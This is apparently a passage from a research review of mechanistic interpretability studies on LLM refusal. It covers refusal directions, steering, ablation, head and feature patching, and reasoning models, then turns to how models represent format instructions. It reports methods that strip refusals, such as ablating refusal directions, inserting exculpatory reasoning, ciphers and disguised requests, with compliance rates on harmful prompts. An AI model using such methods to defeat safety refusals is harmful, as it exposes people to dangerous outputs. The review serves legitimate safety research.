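Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They calculated 11 refusal directions for different kinds of prompt, including unsafe prompts, prompts too vague to answer, requests for something the model can't do, prompts that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals.

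Joad and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 9B with any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect, although most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and a few were nearly perpendicular. They used 200 test prompts, 50 for each combination of harmful or harmless and refused or accepted. As they increased the steering strength, the model refused more of both the harmful and harmless prompts, until it was refusing almost everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy, asked for missing information or gently deflected the request. Joad and colleagues compare the directions' shared effect to a single control knob. They found the same broad pattern in Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model.

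Some of the similarity may come from how they constructed the directions. For most of the 11, they subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages lie at equal distances from a common centre, in perpendicular directions, subtracting the third from each of the others gives two vectors with a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore arise even if the different kinds of refusal had little in common. The shared pool might also help explain the shared effect, because each direction leads away from the same prompts, which the model normally answers. But the over-refusal direction, which doesn't use this pool, has a similar effect. High steering strengths could also hide differences, since two directions look identical once both make the model refuse everything.

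Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialised features for particular subjects and styles. They examined only the token just before the answer, which they note captures the model's commitment to a response better than its earlier processing of the input. The shared core is therefore evidence about refusal, but provides little evidence about whether the model judges different harms in the same way.

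*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding the direction for either type of refusal generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered. The effect was largest in Llama and smaller in Gemma. The choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing. This agrees with the result that different refusal directions act as a single control over whether a model refuses, but the difference in reasons suggests that the two directions carry different information.

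The results from Wollschläger and Joad don't conflict, because several signals can contribute to one decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is at least 1, where a and b are readings along two independent directions. A harmless prompt starts at (0,0), and adding 1 to either reading causes a refusal, so the directions seem interchangeable. A harmful prompt starts at (1,1), and the model complies only when both readings are removed, which makes the directions seem separate.

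Joad and colleagues' ablations are consistent with this. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals and over-refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. These results would have conflicted with those of Wollschläger and colleagues if the directions had also been interchangeable under ablation.

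Because steering acts as a single control on refusal, the refusal rate alone can't show whether harm judgment has changed. A higher rate could mean that the model judges the request more harmful, that it represents the answer as unknown, or that the researcher has promoted refusal directly. The inversion task is useful despite its flaws because it measures a second behaviour that should respond differently to harm and refusal.

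### When the model reasons first

These experiments mostly involve models that begin their answer straight after the prompt. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, which gives them many more chances to reach or reverse a decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, with five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain of thought, so the prompt alone had not determined the outcome.

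In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning could determine whether the model refused. For one harmful request, it refused in all 15 runs when that sentence described someone asking how to commit the crime, but complied almost every time when a very similar sentence had the model itself working out how the crime might be done. Removing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

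In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the activations from those of the written reasoning in the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model. They selected 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, then subtracted a refusal direction under several conditions.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
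| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The model was harder to steer when its original reasoning was kept, presumably because the answer could still draw on the objections in that reasoning. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, that reasoning favoured compliance, and about half of the effect remained after the steering stopped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought both carry the refusal signal.

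The researchers did not measure how often the model complies when they remove its reasoning without steering it, so some of the increase from about 40% to 70% could come from forcing a reasoning model to answer in an unfamiliar way. The 94% and 48% figures do not depend on this comparison.

The steering may also have changed more than refusal. Yang and colleagues based their direction on refused harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, which again mixes refusal with harm. Reading the results informally, they noticed that the model stressed ethical objections in its original reasoning but left them out when steered. The steered model may have been less inclined to refuse, or it may have judged the requests to be less harmful. Asking it whether each request could cause harm would help distinguish these explanations.

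Reblitz-Richardson obtained similar reversals in GPT-OSS-20B by writing part of the analysis for the model. Incriminating reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests, and exculpatory reasoning made it comply with six of ten harmful ones. The activations also moved along the refusal direction as he strengthened the exculpatory text. But about one in five random directions showed an equally large movement, so this doesn't show that the text worked through the refusal direction in particular.

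A model can also show internal signs of refusal while reasoning and then not refuse in its answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the prompt and chain of thought. In models with weak safety behaviour, the probe's refusal score for harmful prompts rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning, a pattern they call the *refusal cliff*. Models that refused more reliably showed little or no drop.

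Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small group of attention heads that write against refusal at those last tokens. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and increased refusals. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that reasoning supports refusal, and the drop occurs in the same DeepSeek-trained Llama that they studied. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model already refused, so they selected cases where its reasoning had ended in refusal. Yin and colleagues included many requests that it went on to answer.

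Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during reasoning as an intention to refuse, which the model later suppresses. The score could also reflect harm judgment, in which case the model recognises the harm throughout its reasoning but never forms a stable decision to refuse. The researchers trained the probe on harmful requests that were refused and everyday ones that were answered, so either harm judgment or an intention to refuse would have raised its score. They also trained it at the final token and applied it to earlier ones, where the same direction may have a different meaning. The head ablation shows that the closing tokens affect the outcome, but it is compatible with both interpretations.

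## Tracing the path from harm detection to refusal

If harm judgment feeds into refusal, some components must carry information from one to the other. Steering can't identify them, because every later component can respond to a direction added to the residual stream. Several studies have therefore used patching to trace this path through individual heads, features and layers. None of these studies varies the format of the answer.

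Suppose one attention head is active whenever a request is harmful, and a later head is active whenever the model refuses. The first may drive the second, or both may respond to some earlier component. Their activity would look the same in either case. To tell the difference, a researcher can run a harmful request and replace only the first head's output with its output from a matched harmless request. All earlier components keep their values from the harmful request.

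Let u, d and r be the signals of the earlier component, the detection head and the refusal head. Each is 1 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless one. The researcher then patches d from 1 to 0:

| Arrangement | r after the patch | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause only (r = u) | 1 | 0% |
| Chain only (r = d) | 0 | 100% |
| Both (r = 0.7u + 0.3d) | 0.7 | 30% |

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched for a refusal circuit in prefilled answers. Overwriting the whole residual stream restored refusal completely, but so did a control patch taken from harmless prompts. A patch therefore has to be narrower to help locate the circuit.

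### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, applied this test to six open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model". To find *detection heads*, they measured how much each head's attention from the prompt's last token to the changed word increased when that word was harmful.

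*Refusal heads* are the attention heads that write most strongly along a refusal direction while the model is refusing. At each layer, this direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the tokens of its refusals and on those of its helpful answers.

Switching off the detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' output, while switching off an equal number of random heads had little effect. Such ablation can in principle rule out a shared upstream cause, because it leaves everything upstream untouched, though Chu and colleagues argue that it can't do so alone. Its main weakness is that setting a head to zero may give later layers an input they never normally receive. Patching avoids this by using an output that the head produces in ordinary operation.

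The table gives the share of the gap in refusal-head output, between harmful and harmless prompts, that patching the detection heads explained.

| Model | Harmless output put into harmful run | Harmful output put into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

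In five of the six models, the detection heads influence the refusal heads, so a shared cause can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for much of the gap, because removing the harmful signal from the detection heads left 65% to 80% of it in place.

In every model, adding a harmful signal through the detection heads substantially activated the refusal heads, while removing it had a smaller effect, presumably because other components also carry information about the harm. This resembles an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough to turn on the output.

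It is less certain that the detection heads detect harm. Chu and colleagues selected them for attending to the changed word, and the patch copies everything that word contributes, whether or not it relates to danger. They therefore measured the heads' signal on other kinds of prompt. Alarming words alone evidently don't produce the full signal. In Qwen3, the signal averaged 0.276 for harmful requests, 0.082 for harmless requests that sound harmful, and 0.049 for ordinary ones. In Llama 2, the averages were 0.065, 0.017 and 0.020.

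But this test measures the heads' contribution along the *refusal* direction, so a head that pushed the model towards refusing without representing harm itself would score just as well. The four groups of prompts that Zhao and colleagues used would help distinguish the two kinds of head. A head that tracks harm should respond to harmful requests that the model accepts, but not to harmless ones that it refuses.

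Llama 3 also needs an explanation. Chu and colleagues suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. Yet when they switched off the top 1% of the components they had identified, the share of its answers judged safe under an adversarial-suffix attack fell from 75% to 2%, the largest drop of the six. The identified components clearly matter in Llama 3 even though the patch found almost no path between the two kinds of head. This ablation removed detection heads, refusal heads and MLP neurons together, and Chu and colleagues report no random control for it, so it doesn't show which of them Llama 3 depends on. (They also built a defence by scaling up the weights of the same components.)

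### Features for harm and refusal

A single head can do several jobs at once, which makes it an awkward unit for separating harm from refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with features from a learned dictionary instead. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in four steps:

1. At each layer, take the ten features closest to the refusal direction.
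2. Estimate how much each affects the first word of the answer, and keep the top 20 across all layers.
3. Repeat this for seven categories of harm. Call the features that appear in every category *refusal features* and the rest *harm features*.
4. Reverse and amplify the harm features by multiplying their activations by −3, and measure the refusal features at the template tokens.

Multiplying the harm features by −3 weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random features weakened the refusal features by 5% and 19%. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as refusals usually do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. The random set was a hundred times larger than the set of harm features, which makes it a fairer control because most features are zero on any given prompt and multiplying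 them by −3 changes nothing.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the harm features affect refusal through the refusal features. They changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. Llama still mostly refused, as expected if its harm features affect its behaviour mainly through the refusal features. Gemma gave harmful answers more often, so its harm features may also affect its output in another way.

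The two sets of features may be misnamed, though. The analysis considered only features close to the refusal direction, so it would have missed any feature that represents harm along a very different direction. A feature that appears for only some categories also isn't necessarily a harm feature. Joad and colleagues found refusal features that specialise in particular subjects and styles, and the method would label these as harm features. The experiment gives good evidence that some refusal-related features drive others, but weaker evidence that the first group is the model's harm judgment.

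Yeo and colleagues also compared plain harmful requests, which the model refused, with versions disguised well enough that it answered. In Llama, the disguise weakened the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, it weakened them by 73% and 49%. In Llama, the path seems to fail mostly after detection, whereas in Gemma detection weakens too.

A similar gap appears when a request reaches a model through a tool call. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harm remains readable although refusal changes. However, in the models where the study could estimate both the harm and refusal directions, their cosine similarity was 76% to 97% of the maximum attainable, far from the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining signal represents harm or a remnant of refusal.

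### Harm alone or wider moral content

A model that judges a request harmful may also represent it as dishonest, cruel or unfair. Reblitz-Richardson used patching to test how much of this wider moral content affects refusal in OLMo-3-7B.

He used pairs of requests with similar wording. In one pair, the harmful request asks for help embezzling from an employer and the harmless one asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. He also built a moral subspace, a set of directions along which morally loaded and morally neutral texts differ. Patching can be restricted to the first k of these directions:

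h' = h + P_k(h_twin − h)

P_k keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the k directions, so everything else in the activation stays as it was. He then measured how far each patch moved the model along its refusal direction and along its moral-judgment direction. The *transfer* is the ratio

R(k) = (effect of the restricted patch) / (effect of the full patch)

In the first 23 pairs, for example, the full patch moved the refusal reading by 0.083. A patch along the harm direction alone moved it by 0.026, a transfer of about 0.31, while a patch along three random directions moved it by 0.0005.

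Increasing k gives the *rank sweep*. These are the results after he added 19 more pairs, for a total of 42:

| Moral directions patched (k) | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the patch includes more directions, its effect on moral judgment keeps growing, while its effect on refusal levels off after three. That level is close to the transfer for the harm direction alone, which is 0.33 over all 42 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on harm but not on the other moral content that its moral judgment uses.

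The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. About 76% of the full patch's effect on refusal lies outside all 16 moral directions. The harm direction also lies partly outside them, but it accounts for only a third of the effect on its own. Most of the effect therefore comes from something other than the measured moral content or the measured harm direction. The source could be a kind of harm that one direction doesn't capture, the topic, or remaining differences in wording between the paired requests.

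The sample is also small for a comparison of two curves. At k = 16, the 95% interval for refusal (0.13 to 0.41) excludes the value for moral judgment, but it does not account for the uncertainty in that value. Reblitz-Richardson directly tested only one difference between the two curves. The interval for that difference was −0.07 to 0.39, and he estimates that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs produced a similar plateau for refusal when analysed alone, but they provide no new test of the moral-judgment curve, which comes from a separate set of pairs used in every run.

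OLMo also refuses only about 17% of the most severe requests in the graded test, so the sweep measures movement along a refusal direction rather than changes in the model's behavior.

Other models gave different results:

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment | Harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not reported |
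| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, refusal responds to the moral subspace as broadly as moral judgment does. This fits the earlier finding that ablating Llama's refusal direction also damages its moral judgments. Qwen's refusal responds to more than the single harm direction, but with 19 pairs the gap between its refusal and its moral judgment (0.12, interval −0.04 to 0.25) is too uncertain to classify. At layer 12, where OLMo and Llama can be compared directly, OLMo's gap falls to 0.10, so the contrast between the two models is real but smaller than in the main result.

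Llama's refusal also seems to be fixed earlier. Patching out harmful content reduced its refusal reading at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, although patching harmful content in at layer 16 increased the reading. If Llama 3 behaves like the closely related Llama 3.1, this could explain why removing the detection signal barely weakened its refusal heads in Chu and colleagues' experiments. Neither study tests that explanation.

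At the other extreme, arguments written into GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought could reverse its decisions either way. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, exculpatory reasoning reversed five of ten refusals, one fewer than the first time. He did not run the rank sweep on this model, so the only evidence that its refusal depends on harm is the cosines between directions. He suggests that refusals based on a narrower signal may be easier to reverse, but this is a guess, because the models also differ in size, training and design.

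An ablation in OLMo complicates the idea that the model's refusals don't depend on moral judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson projected out the moral-judgment direction at layer 16, refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 74. Projecting out each of five random directions changed none of the refusals. Projecting out the refusal direction barely changed the accuracy of moral judgments, so the influence may run only from moral judgment to refusal. But it is strange that removing the moral-judgment direction increased refusals, and equally strange that removing the refusal direction at the same layer raised them to 78. Projecting out a direction at a single layer evidently doesn't just remove the behaviour it is named after, so the 12 extra refusals may have no simple interpretation.

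### Training methods and other architectures

The path might only reflect how developers train particular models. To test this, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods on each. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds a written justification before each answer. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They then patched activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 256 pairs.

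In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After reasoning-augmented training, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly across heads and MLPs after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but it was uneven and dominated by MLPs after reasoning-augmented training. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three types of training.

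This is a problem for any account of refusal in terms of attention heads alone, because the same base model, trained on the same skill, can end up relying on different kinds of component. The details are less certain. Nguyen and colleagues examined only the five most influential layers of each model and the top heads within them, so they could have missed weaker contributions elsewhere. When they resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was fairly stable in Qwen but not in Gemma, where the rank correlation was 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO. ORPO also used a different number of safety examples from supervised fine-tuning, so the training objective wasn't the only difference between them.

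They also steered at what they call *recognition* layers, where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was largest relative to the size of the activations, and *execution* layers, where patching had the largest effect. In Gemma with reasoning-augmented training, steering towards refusal reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points at the recognition layers and 5.8 at the execution layers. In Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. These results would fit with harm recognition coming first and later layers acting on it, but the large difference between harmful and harmless prompts could equally reflect an early decision to refuse, and an earlier intervention has more layers left in which to take effect.

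Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied models that use attention only in part or not at all. Falcon-Mamba is a *state-space model*, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. RWKV-6 is another kind of recurrent network, and Zamba2 combines a state-space backbone with some attention. They ran the same prompts through each model and Llama, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into that model. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers.

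| Model and place of ablation | No ablation | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, recurrent output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the imported direction worked about as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. In Zamba2, the state-space part had most of the control. The RWKV-6 result is less convincing because a random direction also broke a third of the model's refusals.

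Refusal clearly doesn't require attention. Bosco and Srinivasan also argue that the models share one representation, because a rotation can't create a direction that wasn't there. But a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. Since they fitted it to harmful and harmless prompts, it would tend to align the axes that separate the two groups in each model. Their better evidence comes from testing probes on categories of harm they had left out of the training data. On those categories, a harm probe transferred from Llama was about as accurate as Falcon-Mamba's own and had trouble with the same ones. Because the direction is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the models could share a representation of harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

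Falcon-Mamba also contains harm information that its refusals do not depend on. Each layer computes a *step size*, which controls how much a new token changes the running state. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording, a probe on the step size separated the two with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But fixing the step size to a constant left refusals unchanged.

### A compact circuit or a distributed one

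Reblitz-Richardson traced which components write the refusal signal at OLMo's control token and found no small group of heads that made up the whole path from harm to refusal. Researchers could have directly inspected or repaired such a small *circuit* (a set of components that together carry out a computation). The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the total signal. None of the top ten heads mainly copied harm information from the request.

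Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the start of this path in refusals of harmful requests by Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and of politically sensitive requests by Qwen3-8B. In each model he identified a *gate*, an early attention head that seems to start the process, and *amplifiers*, later heads that strengthen the refusal signal. Switching off the gate reduced the contribution of 10 of the 14 later heads he tested.

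The gates themselves have small effects. Replacing a gate's output on a sensitive prompt with its output on the matching harmless prompt closed 1.1% to 8.5% of the gap between the two prompts in how unlikely the harmless answer was. In Qwen, the gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a search for the largest contributors would have missed it.

Frank also had people label Phi's answers after different ablations:

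| Heads switched off in Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

A small group of heads can carry only a fraction of the refusal signal, so finding ten heads does not show that the circuit is compact. Suppose 100 heads each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 95. Switching off any six heads, whether random or chosen, would end refusal, although those six supplied only 6% of the score. The random controls of Chu and colleagues show that real heads are not so equal, but Frank reports no test with ten random heads. Gemma still refused 29 of 30 requests with a large group of heads switched off.

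The evidence favours a distributed path in which some heads matter much more than others and the important parts differ between models. Even in such a path, a single head can sometimes trigger refusal. In Phi, removing the gate head had almost no effect, but inserting its output could restore refusal. Phi stopped refusing harmful requests when Frank encoded them in a simple cipher. When he inserted the gate's output from the plain version of each request, Phi refused 58 of 120 by an automated count. The same procedure restored no refusals in Qwen, even with up to ten heads, although Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain requests by the same count.

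## How models represent instructions about form

The experiments described so far mostly separate harm from refusal and rarely vary the form of the answer. To tell whether instruction following is separate from harm judgment or refusal, we also need to know what a model represents when a prompt ends with "as a numbered list". Researchers have studied this with harmless requests, using much the same tools as for refusal, so most of their results concern instruction following alone.

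### Vectors for format, length and words

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, treat an instruction as a constraint that can be attached to different requests. They paired each request with a version that adds the instruction, such as a request for facts about a footballer with and without a demand for JSON (a structured format that programs can read). They then took the difference between the two versions' mean activations at the last token of the prompt and scaled it to a vector u of length one. Because both prompts in a pair contain the same request, its content largely cancels out, leaving the effect of the instruction and anything that all added instructions have in common.

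To steer towards a format, they add the vector with a strength that depends on the current activation:

h' = h + cu,  c = z̄ − u·h

Here z̄ is the average reading along u for prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 8 and a token's reading is 3, c is 5. If the token's reading is 9, c is −1. Either way the reading becomes 8, which guards against making too large a change. They apply this at one layer and at every token position. They choose the layer by its results on separate prompts and check that the text stays fluent.

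They tested the vectors on Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. When the format instruction was left out of the prompt, the models still met it about 10% of the time by accident, for example by happening to write a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the instruction was in the prompt, accuracy was already between 60% and 90%, and steering noticeably improved two of the four models. A single direction can thus make a model follow some instructions it was never given, though much less reliably than the written instruction does.

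The vectors also lose detail. One IFEval instruction asks the model to end its answer with a particular sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. Steering worked poorly for this instruction, probably because averaging over the prompts removes the specific wording.

Vectors for instructions about form may also encode subject matter. Stolfo and colleagues checked which words each vector makes more likely. The JSON vector promotes an opening brace and the word "json", as expected, but the vector for answering in Urdu promotes "Islam" and "Pakistan". If a vector for form also encodes subject matter, its effect on safety behaviour might come from the subject matter.

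Unlike format, length has one vector that covers a range of instructions. The researchers computed a conciseness vector from requests such as "The answer should be brief" and varied its strength. In one example, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as the strength rose from 0 to 40. The same vector helped Phi-3 keep to explicit limits of one to five sentences, although none of the requests used to compute it included a number.

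Instructions about particular words need a separate vector for each word, which the researchers could compute from 20 examples. They first tried to exclude a word by adding a vector built from prompts that forbid it, but this made the model *more* likely to use the word. Subtracting a vector for including the word had the intended effect. The first vector, an average difference at the last token, had evidently captured the forbidden word but not the prohibition. Since models often obey such instructions, the prohibition must affect the answer in some way that this vector misses.

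### Combining vectors and moving them between models

Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 towards two constraints at once, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best. (Earlier attempts by others to merge several vectors into one had largely failed.) Phi-3 followed both constraints better when steered for format and length together, and also when steered to write in lowercase and avoid a given word.

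These constraints are compatible, since an answer can be both short and in lowercase. But a numbered list of rumours and a refusal usually need different first words. Success with compatible constraints therefore gives little evidence about what happens when a format instruction conflicts with a refusal, and Stolfo and colleagues expect difficulties with conflicting instructions.

Format vectors also transfer from a chat model to its *base model*, the version trained only to predict text. In both sizes of Gemma 2, the chat model's vectors made the base model follow instructions more often. In the smaller size, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. The base model must therefore already contain much of what turns a format signal into formatted text, and later training seems to provide a clearer signal.

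### How many features an instruction needs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used sparse autoencoders to break instructions into smaller features. They found that a mean-difference vector computed from one wording of an instruction barely worked when they rephrased it. To find features that belong to the instruction rather than its wording, they wrote each instruction in six ways, including versions in Chinese, German and Japanese. They then ranked features by how often adding the instruction switched them on, and steered with the top k:

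h' = h + Σ α_i f_i

Each f_i is the direction of one feature, and α_i is its average strength when the instruction is present.

Steering Gemma-2-2B with a single feature never made it translate into French, even when the feature clearly concerned translation. Five or fewer features achieved almost nothing. With 15, the model fully followed the instruction about 25% of the time and at least partly followed it about 70% of the time. Using more than 15 made the results worse. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several high-level concepts.

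Five features may have failed simply because the total change was too small, since each added feature makes it larger. Comparing 5 and 15 features with the total change held at the same size would settle this.

Steering also worked best at the last layer. Using features from one layer earlier cut the partial success rate from 64% to 33%, and still earlier layers failed. After the last layer, the model only has to convert its activations into word probabilities, so a vector added there can do little except make certain words more likely. One of the strongest features promotes "French", "France" and "Paris". Promoting such words would produce answers that introduce a French translation without properly providing one, and the partial successes include answers like this. The features may therefore reflect the words used to carry out an instruction more than how the model represents the instruction.

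### Where linear descriptions fail

A vector added at one layer assumes that the instruction has an effect there that doesn't depend much on other layers. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, before and after instruction training. They used simple tasks that share a query but need different answers, such as naming an animal's typical colour or stating whether it can fly. Their patching experiment had three steps:

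1. Run the full prompt and save the residual stream at the last token of the instruction.
2. Run the query alone after a filler token, so that the model sees the animal's name but no instruction.
3. Repeat the second run while overwriting the filler token's activations with the saved ones, at one layer or at two.

They then measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words. For the question about flying, patching layers 3 and 7 together raised the answer by more than the sum of the gains from patching each alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this effect *superadditive* and found it in every model and task.

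Part of the effect could come from the researchers' main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank. Suppose either patch alone moves the answer from 100th place to 10th, and both together move it to first. The reciprocal rises by 0.09 for each single patch and by 0.99 for the pair, even if each patch adds the same amount to the answer's underlying score. But they saw the same pattern in the underlying score, so the measure can't explain all of the effect.

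The setup might also contribute because the filler token has no instruction before it to attend to. The information supplied by one patch may fade or go out of date in later layers, and a second patch would renew it. In an ordinary prompt, the model could renew it by attending to the instruction again.

A linear probe identified the task from the same activations with over 98% accuracy, even across 200 rewordings of each instruction. However, the instruction's effect is not a sum of separate effects from each layer, which could be one reason why steering at a single layer recovers only part of what a written instruction achieves. Patching components one at a time could also miss some that matter only in combination, like the inputs to a logic gate that needs both. The path from harm detection to refusal looked more like a gate where either input is enough, although different researchers studied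 it in different models.

The probe was just as accurate on the base models. Instruction training therefore doesn't create the ability to tell these instructions apart.

To see how models use an instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed the strongest attention links from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Nearly the same heads were active for different instructions in the earliest layers, but the active heads differed by task in later layers. The researchers describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors" that determine the query's route through the later layers. This part of the evidence is correlational because they did not switch off any heads. The tasks are also simpler than most format rules, though a few do fix the form of the answer, such as "yes" or "no".

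### Tracing instructions back to the weights

Activation patching shows where a signal matters while the model runs, but the component that carries the signal may only be passing on something computed earlier. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, looked for the source by copying weights instead of activations. They gave a base model and its instruction-trained version the same prompt, and replaced the weights of one attention head or one neuron (a single unit inside an MLP) in the base model with those from the trained version.

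To judge the effect, they computed an instruction vector with the method of Stolfo and colleagues and measured how closely the model's activation aligned with it. If s is this similarity, the share of the gap that a component restores is

E = (s_patched − s_base) / (s_trained − s_base)

If the base model scores 0.2, the trained model 0.8 and the patched model 0.35, the component restores a quarter of the gap.

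Sun and colleagues studied six IFEval instructions, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B, with some results from larger models. Their most detailed results are for an instruction to write entirely in capital letters:

| Components | Effect of switching them off | Effect of restoring them alone in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons | Performance collapses | Substantial recovery |
| Middle-layer heads | Performance drops sharply | Little recovery |
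| Later heads | Some matter | Little recovery |
| Later neurons | Performance collapses | Substantial recovery |

The researchers interpret this as a sequence in which early neurons form the instruction signal, heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. The heads attend much more strongly to the words of the instruction than the same heads in the base model. Restoring the heads alone has little effect, presumably because the base model has no strong signal for them to pass on.

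The sequence held across all six instructions, but the top-ranked heads and neurons for different instructions had limited overlap. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction and tested the model on all six, the recovery was usually strongest for that instruction. Others also improved somewhat, so the components aren't fully separate.

Two methodological choices limit these conclusions. Sun and colleagues picked the six IFEval instructions whose vectors were strong enough to use, so the analysis omits instructions that a single direction describes badly. They also mostly relied on an estimate that takes seconds, because testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for even the smallest model. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons agreed with the exact ranking 80% of the time in the smallest model but only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter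 one, so the neuron rankings in the larger models are less certain.

### One signal or many

A model could represent each instruction separately and still have a general signal for whether it will comply. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, searched for such a signal in four models by training a probe to predict, before the answer began, whether the model would follow the instruction. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

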